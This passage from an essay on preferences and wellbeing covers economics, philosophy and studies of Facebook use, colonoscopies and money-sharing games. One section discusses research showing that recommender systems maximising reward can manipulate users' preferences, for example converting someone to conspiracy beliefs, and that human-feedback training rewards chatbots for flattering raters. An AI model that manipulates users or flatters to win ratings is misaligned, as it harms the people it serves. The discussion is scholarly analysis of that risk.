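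Suppose a pill like Faith's makes the woman prefer scrolling but teaches her nothing, and leaves each kind of evening exactly as pleasant, sociable and instructive as before. A desire theorist who counts present preferences must conclude that scrolling has become better for her. An observer who uses preferences as evidence has no reason to change his estimate, because the new preference carries no information about her evenings. A desire theorist could agree with the observer by counting only preferences with the right kind of history, but would then have to say which kinds of history are right.

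The assistant's reassurance is harder to treat as a mere pill, because the woman may say she has discovered that she never liked novels much. A hedonist could check this against how she felt while reading, and might conclude that her later preferences are the better guide. An objective-list theorist might think she has lost an ability to recognise something good. Both treat her preferences as evidence of her wellbeing, but they disagree about which preferences to trust because they disagree about what wellbeing is.

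### When the system can change the preferences

Carroll and colleagues put the choice into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. In a simplified version of their notation, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. If θ₀ is her state at the start and θₜ her state at step t, two natural targets for the system are:

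- initial reward: R(θ₀, 1) + R(θ₀, 2) + …
- real-time reward: R(θ₁, 1) + R(θ₂, 2) + …

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he scores doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Over two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward leaves him alone, because 10 + 10 is more than −100 + 100. Over three steps, it converts him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 10 + 10 + 10.

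Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the person's best achievable long-run average score is higher after the change, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. With the woman's scores, reassurance overtakes encouragement after the thirtieth evening. But planning over a shorter period does not always solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later.

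"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight notions of alignment and finds a fault in each. One of its examples, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences by which the system judges outcomes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | The system converts Bob |
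| Final reward | Those held at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection, and converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | It can lock people into old views, and it pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
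| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the system may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | The system serves clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
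| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have; none may rank the result below doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Existing recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning roughly maximise real-time reward, because clicks reflect what a user wants at that moment. Standard training of chatbots on human feedback is closer to maximising final reward, if we treat each word as a step, because people rate an answer after reading it. This creates an incentive to flatter them before they give the rating.

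One could object that these count as failures only by Carroll and colleagues' own standard. A hedonist who believed that Bob's scores measured pleasure would say the conversion did him good. Carroll and colleagues concede that readers may reject their verdicts on particular cases, but they question whether anyone can compare the scores of two different selves. If the original Bob could raise his objection from −100 to −1,000 to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob could raise his approval to outweigh it, and neither would have a reason to stop.

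In a second example, Diana is slumped on the couch scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob from conspiracies would let the trainer nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can give both answers. A fuller description of their lives would distinguish the cases, but someone would have to decide which added facts make a change of preference welcome.

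The last notion in the table avoids that decision by requiring agreement. It extends a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges. The philosopher L.A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Pettigrew pointed out that the nudge might have produced that judgement, so he required agreement beforehand as well.

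Under this rule the woman's assistant can't help her. Without the assistant, she would read on 20 evenings and scroll on 80, which scores 280 by her earlier preferences and 700 by her later ones. Each evening she switches from scrolling to reading raises the first score by 4 and lowers the second by 5, and each switch from reading to scrolling does the reverse. Any change therefore makes her worse off by one set of preferences, so the rule forbids it. A loss by her later preferences is enough to rule out a change even if the assistant never tries to alter her preferences, because the rule counts every set of preferences the assistant could have brought about.

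Later papers still have to decide which changes are welcome. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and notes that choosing a remedy depends on knowing what caused the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on conversations with AI assistants, treats a user's value judgements as distorted if the AI changes them in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". Anyone applying that definition to the woman has to decide whether her authentic values are the reader's or the scroller's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes modelling and steering how preferences develop, but acknowledges that the aim is underdetermined until someone says which changes count as improvements.

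### Sour grapes

Philosophers and economists were already arguing about which preference changes to trust when people adapt to deprivation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In Elster's sense, an adaptive preference forms unintentionally, because a person can't have what she would otherwise want. Sen argued that people with no hope of a better life often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in rural India who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it because they had known nothing else. An observer who counts only their present preferences will greatly underestimate how much their deprivation harms them.

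Hedonists face the same difficulty, since someone who has learned to enjoy small comforts does enjoy them. An objective-list theorist can say directly that clean water and good health are good for these women whether or not they miss them.

Critics object that calling a preference adaptive already relies on a standard of what is good. Elster's definition seems to avoid this because it concerns how a preference arose. He distinguishes adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. Someone who has learned from experience should keep her new preference when her old options return, while an adaptive preference is likely to reverse. Suppose the woman took a second job, had no time to read, and stopped wanting to. If the job ends and she wants to read again, her indifference to novels was probably adaptive, and an observer can establish this without any view about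 the value of novels.

It is harder for him to justify disregarding the indifference. Nussbaum observes that children who want to fly like birds also stop wanting what they can't have as they grow up, and are probably better off for it. To treat the children's adaptation as sensible and the village women's as harmful, we need a view about which options people ought to have. Nussbaum offers one in her list of central human capabilities, which includes bodily health.

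A desire theorist could use a test like Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's consumer autonomy, and disregard a preference only if the person would reject it on learning how she came to have it. This would rule out many preferences formed through resignation, but someone who has adapted completely may also approve of how she came to have her preferences. An observer who still overrules her is using a standard she doesn't share.

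Elster's definition also doesn't cover the woman whose assistant talked her out of reading. She could have picked up the novel on any evening, so lack of access isn't why she lost interest.

### Preferences that fix only a range

Preferences are endogenous when they depend on the policy under assessment. Beck earlier proposed trusting whichever preference fits best with a person's other attitudes. In *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), he argues that this works for nudges in a cafeteria but can fail for policies large enough to change those other attitudes. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) argue that climate policy is likely to change preferences over the long periods it has to cover, and that such changes can alter the best rate for a carbon tax.

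Beck's example is Ljubljana, which announced a plan in 2007 that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents protested, but most approved once the centre was car-free. Perhaps they had feared that shops would close and then saw them stay open. In that case their later preferences were better informed, and we should trust those. But perhaps people just prefer whatever arrangement is in place. If living without cars also changed how much they enjoyed being outdoors or cared about a quick journey, we have no stable set of attitudes to test either preference against.

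Beck therefore stops looking for the one preference that counts. He starts from Bernheim and Rangel's rule, excludes choices that rest on false beliefs, and takes any remaining disagreement as a sign that the person's preferences are imprecise and determine only a range of values. In an example he takes from Bernheim, Simon would sell his football tickets for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the match. He would want €100 if he wrongly believed that they were for seats. Beck excludes the €100 and concludes that the tickets are worth between €20 and €30 to Simon, with no exact value. In an article on precision, Thoma gives this view some support by arguing that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that anyone can measure their welfare precisely.

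The range may be too wide to be useful. Suppose an efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner €1,500 or costing her €1,000. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, the appliance is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = −€250 to her. If a law made such appliances standard, she might come to weigh losses and gains equally, and the appliance would then be worth €250 to her. Since one value is negative and the other positive, we can't tell from her preferences whether the law would be good for her.

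Beck adds the evidential account of preferences, which lets an observer use other evidence, such as a trial that measures how people fare with the appliance, to choose a point within the range but not outside it. If the trial put the benefit at €400, which is outside the range, the observer could not impose the law on that ground. This is because Beck holds that a policy is legitimate only if it is compatible with what the people affected value, which is a claim about legitimacy rather than welfare.

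For the woman with the phone, an evening's reading is worth somewhere from 5 points less than scrolling to 4 points more. Her preferences don't settle which is better for her, so the assistant could consult evidence about her mood or sleep. This seems better than letting either set of preferences decide alone, and it doesn't require anyone to say what welfare is.

But the assistant can change the limits by changing her preferences. Before it reassured her, all her preferences favoured reading, so the limits ruled out advice to scroll. Now they allow it. Beck lets observers exclude preferences for good reason, and false belief is the clearest such reason, but the assistant told her nothing false. The limits can also be too strict for people who have adapted to deprivation. If the village women would not choose a costly water supply in any circumstances the observer considers, he may not impose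 one for their benefit, however strong his evidence that it would make them healthier.

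## Can choices be evidence of welfare without saying what welfare is?

Beck treats preferences as evidence of welfare when he lets an observer use a trial to pick a point within the range that a person's preferences allow. Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson made the general case for doing so in 2009. They argued that if people seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what is good for them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whichever theory of welfare is true. Economists could then keep estimating welfare from choices and leave the dispute between hedonists and their opponents to philosophers. This is the main argument that inferring welfare from choices doesn't require a theory of wellbeing.

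Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions that a person has to meet before her choice counts as evidence on Hausman's account:

- She has true beliefs about what her options are.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
- She is aiming at her own good.

Suppose a glass contains arsenic. Someone who meets all three conditions will not drink from it. Someone who does may not know what arsenic does, or she may know and drink it because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains arsenic. In either case, her choice is not evidence that drinking it was good for her.

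In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that policymakers' best reason to respond to people's preferences is that preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When preferences are not good evidence, he sees little reason to satisfy them. He can therefore ignore the craving of Parfit's addict unless it indicates something good for the addict.

Hausman applied the idea to behavioural economics in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (Hausman 2022), first published in 2020. Economists who equated welfare with satisfied preference could let each person determine what made her better off. After psychologists showed how erratic people's choices are, economists could no longer defer to those choices so easily. Hausman criticises Sugden's opportunity approach and makes the more modest recommendation that economists keep using preferences as indicators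 of wellbeing, but cautiously.

### Platitudes as a check

To use preferences cautiously, an economist has to know when people meet the conditions. Hausman admits that this takes "some notion of what is good for people", but he thinks platitudes can supply it. His examples are that enjoyment contributes to wellbeing and illness diminishes it. Both are claims about markers of wellbeing, so they leave open what wellbeing is.

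Hersch suggests that a platitude is a claim about wellbeing that people commonly agree is true, other things being equal. For example, it may be a platitude that a weekend of recreation is better for you than a weekend of work, even if Casey would be better off skipping rock climbing on the one weekend when working would earn him an extra million dollars. In principle, we could find out whether a claim is a platitude by asking enough people, though Hersch leaves open how many would have to agree.

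Hersch argues that there is still reason to study choices even if platitudes identify what is good for people, because platitudes cover only the obvious cases. There is no platitude about whether cotton or polyester makes better school uniforms, or about whether people would be better off if the law required them to have health insurance. On his charitable reading of Hausman, we use the obvious cases to find out what kinds of situation people choose well in, and then trust their choices in similar situations where the answer isn't obvious.

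In the case of the woman with the phone, an observer would first look at choices that nobody would argue about. She takes a painkiller when her head aches, wears a coat in the snow and stays in bed with a fever. He concludes that she generally looks after herself, and so trusts her when she picks one novel over another. Whether he may also trust her when she picks the phone over the novel depends on how similar that choice is to wearing a coat. Hersch grants this extrapolation for the sake of argument, because he thinks the account runs into difficulty even with it.

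### Gertrude's wine and Jill's promise

The condition about beliefs is the easiest to apply without a theory. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks from a cup without knowing it is poisoned. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, uses her as an example of an easily explained mistake. She prefers drinking some wine to drinking none, but she doesn't prefer to poison herself. As with the salt in the coffee, supporters of all three theories can agree that the wine is bad for her. They sometimes disagree about which false beliefs matter, as with the charming friend whose disloyalty never comes to light. In most cases, though, an observer can correct for false beliefs about the options without choosing among the theories.

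Hausman adds in a footnote that Gertrude might have known about the poison and drunk it to protect Hamlet. Her beliefs would then have been true, but she would not have been aiming at her own good. To tell whether a chooser is aiming at her own good, an observer has to decide what counts as self-interest, which raises all the difficulties described earlier.

He also has to decide which of a person's preferences to look at. *On Sense and Preference*, by Fanciullo, discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We could say that she drank water despite preferring wine, or that, given her promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo explains this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Jill genuinely desires the wine, meaning that it attracts her. Her desire for water is merely behavioural, meaning that she is disposed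 to act on it, like the desire to see a dentist one dreads. Her choice reveals only what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, whereas Fanciullo argues that genuine preference has the close connection to welfare.

He thinks this distinction best explains why Hausman's approach is plausible. It is also useful to an observer, who should try to find out what attracts Jill as well as what she does. But someone might accept the distinction because they think that getting what attracts us is what makes our lives go well, and they would then be explaining the evidence with a desire theory. An objective-list theorist could reply that honesty within a marriage was better for Jill than a glass of wine, so her choice of water was the better guide to her welfare.

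### Competent at judging what?

Competence is a harder condition to apply without a theory, because a person can be a good judge of one thing and a poor judge of another. Suppose that on each of ten Saturdays the woman can go dancing or stay in and work on a short story. She decides by imagining how each evening will feel, and she picks the more pleasant evening nine times. But on calm reflection, she would stand by only five of her choices. She picks the evening on which she would achieve more only twice, because the story usually goes well when she works on it, but she often goes dancing instead and sometimes stays in when she is stuck.

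If a person picks the better of two options with probability p, whichever one that is, then seeing her choose an option multiplies the odds that it is the better one by p/(1 − p). We can use the ten Saturdays to estimate p.

| What makes an evening better for her | Saturdays on which she picked the better evening | What her next choice does to the odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasure | 9 of 10 | Multiplies them by 9 |
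| What she wants on reflection | 5 of 10 | Leaves them unchanged |
| More achievement | 2 of 10 | Divides them by 4 |

People can agree about everything she did and how each evening turned out, yet disagree about whether her choices show what is good for her. A hedonist would call her an excellent judge of her own good. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying considered desires would say her choices are no better a guide to her welfare than chance. Someone who puts achievement first would conclude that she tends to choose the worse option for herself.

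Hausman could answer that most people aren't like this. Someone who takes a job she loves, with colleagues she likes, over one she hates has probably chosen well by all three standards. For a choice to be evidence of welfare "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts", as he and McPherson put it, p only has to be above one half on each theory we take seriously. An observer could check this for each theory without endorsing any. I think this is the best way to understand the competence condition, and it keeps the account neutral. But the observer then has to set aside the ten Saturdays, and probably the hundred evenings with the phone.

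Hausman himself raises the hard case of Mary, a borderline diabetic on a diet who takes a second portion of chocolate mousse at a dinner party. She regrets it the next morning, when she feels sluggish and has a headache. She knew what was in the mousse, so she made no mistake about her options. Hausman won't conclude from her regret that she truly preferred to abstain, because she may be someone who often indulges and then feels guilty, or an epicure who hasn't yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

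In *Banishing the inner Econ*, Hausman therefore stops looking for Mary's true preferences and relies on prudential rules of thumb, generalisations about good choices that hold broadly but not universally. Putting the healthier food in front will probably help many of a cafeteria's customers and do little harm, though the manager can't know whether it benefits any particular one. Hausman defends automatic enrolment in retirement plans in the same way. Many employees have no settled preference about saving and form one on the spot, influenced by the default. If a different default would have led them to the opposite preference, their enrolment is hardly evidence that saving is good for them.

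This is sensible policy, but it relies on rules of thumb for the judgments about welfare that preferences were supposed to supply. An economist who follows Hausman here could have given his reason for favouring saving and healthy food before anyone made a choice.

### Sarch's objection

It is hard to dispute that people who know their options, judge their own good well and aim at it will tend to choose what is good for them. The dispute is about how often real people meet these conditions, and how anyone could know. The philosopher Alexander Sarch objected in 2015 that nobody had shown self-interested preferences to be reliable evidence of welfare. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites Sarch in arguing that their reliability is hard to establish without relying on a specific theory of welfare. We normally test an indicator by comparing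 it with the thing it indicates, as when we check a fuel gauge by looking in the tank, but there is no agreed way to observe someone's welfare directly.

People mostly avoid poison, treat their pain and keep up with their friends, and nobody needs a theory of welfare to see that these choices are good for them. These platitudes are some evidence that people choose what is good for them, enough to answer a sceptic who thinks that choices might have nothing to do with welfare. But they only cover cases in which the theories agree.

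Kwarciński and Turek (2021), in *Can Normative Economics Be Convincing Without the Notion of Well-Being?*, include stable and consistent preferences among Hausman's conditions, and take behavioural economics to show that people hardly ever meet them all. They conclude that economists need a richer account of wellbeing if it is to remain central to economics. Fumagalli notes that Hausman himself has acknowledged that the conditions are often not all met.

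A defender of the account can reply that partial evidence is still evidence. Suppose the woman picks the better option only six times in ten. One choice then multiplies the odds that the option she chose is better by just 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. But if she chooses the same way ten times and her errors are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58.

The reply assumes that the errors are independent. If she scrolls every night because the phone is beside the sofa, her choices share a cause, and ten evenings of scrolling may be little better as evidence than one. The reply also assumes that p is above one half, which was true only for the hedonist in the example of the ten Saturdays.

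### When the measures conflict

Hersch accepts that choices can be evidence of welfare, but argues that Hausman's reasoning supports other measures just as well. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, or how they felt during each part of the previous day. Governments use objective indices such as the Human Development Index. Platitudes can support all of these measures. One such platitude is that people are usually competent to judge how well their lives are going.

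Platitudes can also show when such a measure fails. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. We can disregard this effect because everyone knows that a dime makes almost no difference to a life. We can likewise distrust the contentment of the beggar in one of Sen's examples. An economist who excludes such unreliable answers from life-satisfaction surveys does what Hausman does with choices, and has equally good grounds for using the remaining answers. There would be equally good grounds for using an index based on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, since it is a platitude that good health makes people better off.

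This matters when two measures conflict. Hersch cites a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996). The patients' preferences barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain they reported and their mean pain over the last three minutes.

A hypothetical procedure lasts five minutes, with pain of 4, 6, 8, 8 and 8 out of 10 in successive minutes. A longer version adds three minutes at the end with pain of 2.

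| | Total pain | Worst pain | Mean of last three minutes | Average of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 34 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight minutes | 40 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

A patient who goes by the last column will choose the longer procedure, although it contains all the pain of the shorter one plus three more minutes of pain. An observer who adds up her pain from moment to moment will recommend the shorter one. The platitude that more pain is worse than less, other things being equal, doesn't settle this, because other things are not equal if the patient will remember the longer procedure as less awful for years afterwards. Hersch argues that we would need the kind of theory Hausman wants to do without to decide whether her choice or her moment-by-moment ratings should prevail.

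Hersch considers the possibility that such conflicts are rare, trivial or small. He answers that a great many policies involve pain and discomfort, and that average income and reported happiness may also diverge over time, which would matter to any government that makes economic growth its main goal. If he is right, policymakers must commit to a theory, choose a measure for practical reasons such as ease of use, or give up trying to promote wellbeing.

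These options seem too stark. A court can learn a great deal from two usually truthful witnesses even if they contradict each other on one point. Hausman claimed only that preferences are evidence of welfare, which they can be even if surveys are too. Policymakers could act where the measures agree and be cautious where they don't.

They could also compare the measures' track records. Suppose people's choices are right in 95 of 100 obvious cases and their survey answers in 85. If the two now conflict, and their errors are unrelated, the choice multiplies the odds in its favour by 19 (95/5), and the survey answer multiplies the odds in its own favour by about 5.7 (85/15). The evidence then favours the choice by a little over 3 to 1, which gives us a reason to prefer that measure even though nobody has said what welfare is.

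The obvious cases are a biased sample. They are obvious because hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists agree about them. A perfect measure of pleasure and a perfect measure of satisfied desire would both be right in all 100 obvious cases. They would still disagree about Parfit's example of the man whose friends deceive him without his ever knowing, and their identical records would give us no reason to prefer either. Track records help us choose between measures when one is simply noisier, as a survey is if a dime can change the answers, but not when both accurately measure different things.

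The history of the thermometer gives the evidential account more support. People used thermometers in the seventeenth century, long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. They could tell the instruments worked because the readings rose and fell with obvious differences between hot and cold. Later they found fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils. Thermometers containing different liquids disagreed slightly between the fixed points, and physicists came to rely on gas thermometers, partly because those agreed well with one another. Platitudes about welfare might serve as its fixed points, and better measures might gradually come to agree on the cases in between.

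The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that measurement can't begin without a theory, but it is less helpful with Hersch's conflicts. Thermometer makers could reasonably assume that their instruments all responded to one quantity, so they could treat disagreement as a sign that an instrument was faulty. With welfare, people disagree about which quantity is the right one. Better measures of pleasure and of satisfied desire would still give different results for the deceived man, because each would be accurate about a different thing.

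### Accepting a theory openly

Fumagalli instead adopts a theory of welfare. He holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences, those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. These lie between her actual preferences and fully idealised ones. He requires informed preferences to be reasonably consistent, but allows the standards of information and consistency to vary with the person and the choice.

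The theory gives him an answer in cases where Hausman has none. If the colonoscopy patient understands both procedures, knows how she will remember each and still prefers the longer one, then on this theory it is better for her. Fumagalli accepts that economists can rely on the evidential account where its conditions hold. He objects that it gives them no guidance where the conditions fail, or where nobody can tell whether they hold.

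In return, Fumagalli has to defend the claim that satisfying informed preferences is what makes people better off. Hausman and McPherson reject it because they think that preferring x to y never makes x better for a person, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli replies that the claim is less demanding than it looks. Someone who accepts it can still say that friendship is good in itself, so long as she thinks it is part of a person's welfare because that person has an informed preference for it. He calls such goods intermediate constituents of welfare. He also points out, correctly, that many cases are uncontested and that other theories have contested cases of their own, but this is no reason to think that his theory gets the contested cases right.

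One of Fumagalli's arguments also seems to need the kind of independent standard that Hausman takes from platitudes. Fumagalli defends his conditions by arguing that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to get "higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than people who satisfy muddled ones. If welfare is simply the satisfaction of informed preferences, this claim is true by definition and can't support the theory. For the claim to be a discovery, he must have some other way of recognising welfare. He might say that the payoffs consist in people achieving their own goals, but he would then have to say which of those goals concern their welfare.

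On the scale of four degrees of commitment, Fumagalli's assumption counts as stating a theory, so anyone who prefers a different one can see where to object. Hausman's account never requires an observer to state one. It is close to neutral when the observer corrects for false beliefs about poisoned wine, or trusts a person who counts on every theory as a good judge of her own good. But an observer advising the colonoscopy patient has to favour either her choice or her ratings. If he always favours the ratings, he has made a matching assumption, because his advice about such procedures will be the same as a hedonist's. He can still call the ratings evidence, and change his mind if patients who took his advice keep telling him they regret it.

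## How often do the measures favoured by different theories disagree about the same people?

The colonoscopy patients' choices and their ratings of pain favour different procedures. If such conflicts were rare, a designer could use whichever measure was cheapest to collect and would seldom give worse advice. To find out how rare they are, researchers have to take two or more measures from the same people, as they have done for social media, jobs, medical procedures and the division of small sums of money.

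### Paying people to leave Facebook

Economists usually value a free service by looking for the smallest payment for which someone would give it up. They ask her to name a price for staying off it for, say, four weeks, and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gets the money and stays off the service. She has no reason to exaggerate. If she would accept $60 but says $100, she gains nothing when the offer is $120, and she misses a deal she would have liked when it is $80.

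Economists who treat choices as a guide to welfare take her price to be what four weeks' use is worth to her. Adding up everyone's prices gives the service's consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) measured both valuations of this kind and reported wellbeing. In their randomised experiment, some users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation raised their reported wellbeing. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Afterwards, they put a lower value on Facebook and used it much less.

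So people who placed a value on Facebook felt better, on average, without it. Whether they were better off without it depends on the assumption that links choice to welfare.

| What the observer assumes | What the price shows | What the rise in reported wellbeing shows | Was leaving good for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose what is best for them | How much they lose by leaving | The reports omit something that users value | No, unless the payment covered the loss |
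| Welfare is how people feel, and their reports measure it | They misjudge how they will feel, or want something else | The benefit itself | Yes, on average |
| Preferences formed after trying both are the best guide | The first price was too high | Perhaps what users learned | No, if they would still need paying to leave |
| Friendship and knowledge are good in themselves | Little, unless users were choosing for the sake of those goods | A gain in one good among several | It depends on how the goods compare |

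The last row is less decisive than it may seem, because the experiment measured several things that could appear on an objective list, and they moved in different directions. People saw more of their friends but knew less about current affairs. We can't tell from a list without weights, such as Fletcher's, whether the gain outweighed the loss.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* interprets the fall in valuations as a sign that traditional metrics may overstate consumer surplus. This is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about which preferences to trust. Suppose, using invented figures, that the woman with the phone asks for $100 to give up an app for four weeks, and afterwards asks for $80 to give it up again. If she has discovered that evenings without the app are better than she expected, $100 was a mistake and $80 is closer to what the app is worth to her. If the four weeks merely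 weakened a habit, her preferences may have changed, and both prices may have been correct when she named them.

Even the first explanation accounts for only part of the gap between her choices and her ratings. She reports feeling better without the app but still wants $80 to leave it. An observer who relies on her ratings thinks both prices have the wrong sign, because she should be willing to pay to leave. People who had left Facebook used it less afterwards, so their later choices moved closer to their ratings. They may have learned what is good for them, or they may have lost their taste for it.

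The experiment is weaker evidence about how many people the two measures disagree on. Each user either left or stayed, so nobody could observe how the same person would have felt under both conditions in the same month. If 100 users leave, and 60 feel better by two points while 40 feel worse by one, the average rises by 0.8 points. If those 40 were also the people who asked for the most money, price and mood would agree about which users the service suited, but the average would not show it.

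The two measures may also have captured different things. A user who leaves Facebook while her friends stay loses touch with them, and her price includes that loss, but she might still prefer that nobody used it. The study took place in the weeks before an election, when Facebook may have been unusually unpleasant and the news unusually important, so the results could differ in a quieter month.

### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

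Facebook's users might not have known how they would feel. Ignorance of this kind can't explain a conflict in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which gave people hypothetical pairs of options. For each pair, people said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them higher subjective wellbeing. Anyone whose answers differ has chosen the option she expects to make her less happy.

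Benjamin and colleagues describe a scenario with two jobs that are almost identical except for their pay and hours. The first pays $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours' sleep on a work night. The second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep. A person might say that she would be happier in the first job but would take the second.

People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, so researchers who want to estimate welfare without choosing a theory could often ask about either choice or happiness and get the same answer. But there were also systematic reversals, whereas careless mistakes would have tended to cancel out. Even after allowing for predicted wellbeing, Benjamin and colleagues could partly explain what people said they would choose by other things they predicted, including their sense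 of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status.

The theories treat these four factors differently. Someone who takes the better-paid job because her family will be happier may be choosing for their sake, in which case a self-interest filter would exclude her choice as evidence against hedonism. An objective-list theorist might well include purpose and control over one's life, but would probably leave out social status. A desire theorist can count all four if the person wants them for herself. A hedonist has to say that a person who sacrificed her own happiness for status either knowingly acted against her interests or wrongly predicted how happy she would be.

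The survey shows that people don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes the question behind this research as whether such choices are mistakes or whether scientists have misunderstood what people want. The survey can't answer that question, because its finding is about motivation and both a hedonist and a desire theorist can accept it.

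Such scenarios also don't show how often the measures conflict in ordinary life. A choice between sleep and $60,000 a year forces people to give up one attractive thing for another. Most daily choices don't, and a study that included choices such as wearing a coat in the snow would find far more agreement, though people seldom need advice about those choices. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and someone who says they would take the job with more sleep might decide otherwise if they actually had to turn down the money.

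Both predictions and memories of happiness can differ from the happiness itself. Redelmeier and Kahneman's colonoscopy patients had all been through the procedure, so they weren't guessing what it would be like. The average of their worst and final pain accounts for about 45% of the variance in their preferences.

The near-absence of a correlation with the procedure's length doesn't by itself show that patients ignored their total pain, because a longer procedure can involve less pain overall. Ten minutes with a pain of 1 add up to 10, while five minutes with a pain of 8 add up to 40. But the two findings together are difficult for a hedonist to explain away. If the patients had cared about every minute equally, they should have minded long procedures more than short ones that were similarly painful from minute to minute.

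### Seven feelings about four dollars

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Douglas Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky tested whether either choices or reported happiness can measure welfare when choosing is itself pleasant or unpleasant. Their experiment used small amounts of real money. In 2021 they recruited 2,800 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and most of their results come from 2,365 of them.

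Each participant divided money with a stranger in seven games. In the first, she could take $4 and leave the stranger nothing, or take $2 and give the stranger 50 cents, and 32% chose to share. Sharing became more attractive in later games. In the last, she could take $2.50 and leave the stranger nothing, or take $2 and give the stranger $2, and 83% shared. In a separate set of tasks, a computer assigned the same amounts instead of letting the participant choose.

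Each participant rated seven feelings from 1 to 5 for every outcome, including those she had rejected. The researchers estimated how closely each feeling was related to choice, holding the other six fixed. The figures below give the percentage-point change in the chance of sharing when a feeling's rating for sharing, minus its rating for the other option, rises by four points, the full length of the scale.

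| Feeling | Change in the chance of sharing |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | +39 |
| Happiness | +31 |
| Satisfaction with the money | +28 |
| Guilt | −13 |
| Sense of unfairness | −10 |
| Sense of fairness | +2 |
| Pride | +1 |

Satisfaction and happiness have the strongest links with choice, so the measures again agree to a large extent. But the other measures also predict choice, which they should hardly do if people chose only what made them happiest and most satisfied. For example, if a participant expects to be equally happy and satisfied with two options that differ only in how guilty she would feel, she is about 6.5 percentage points less likely to choose the one that would make her feel guiltier by two of the four steps on the scale.

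Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky tested whether guilt predicted choices only because people reported their happiness carelessly, which would let guilt carry extra information about how happy they really were. They used each person's ratings in the previous game to correct for noise in the current one, and the estimates hardly changed. That correction assumes that a person's errors in one game are unrelated to her errors in the next, so they also ran a test that doesn't need the assumption. It too rejected the idea that only happiness and satisfaction mattered.

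They used these estimates to put a dollar value on each outcome for the person dividing the money. On their scale, an outcome is worth $4 if it is as good for her as having a computer give her $4, with nothing for the stranger and no mention of an alternative. In the first game, choosing to keep $4 was worth only $2.68 to her on average. In the fourth game, where she could have split $4 equally, keeping it all was worth $2.31. The equal split was worth $4.34 to her, more than the $4 the two players received between them.

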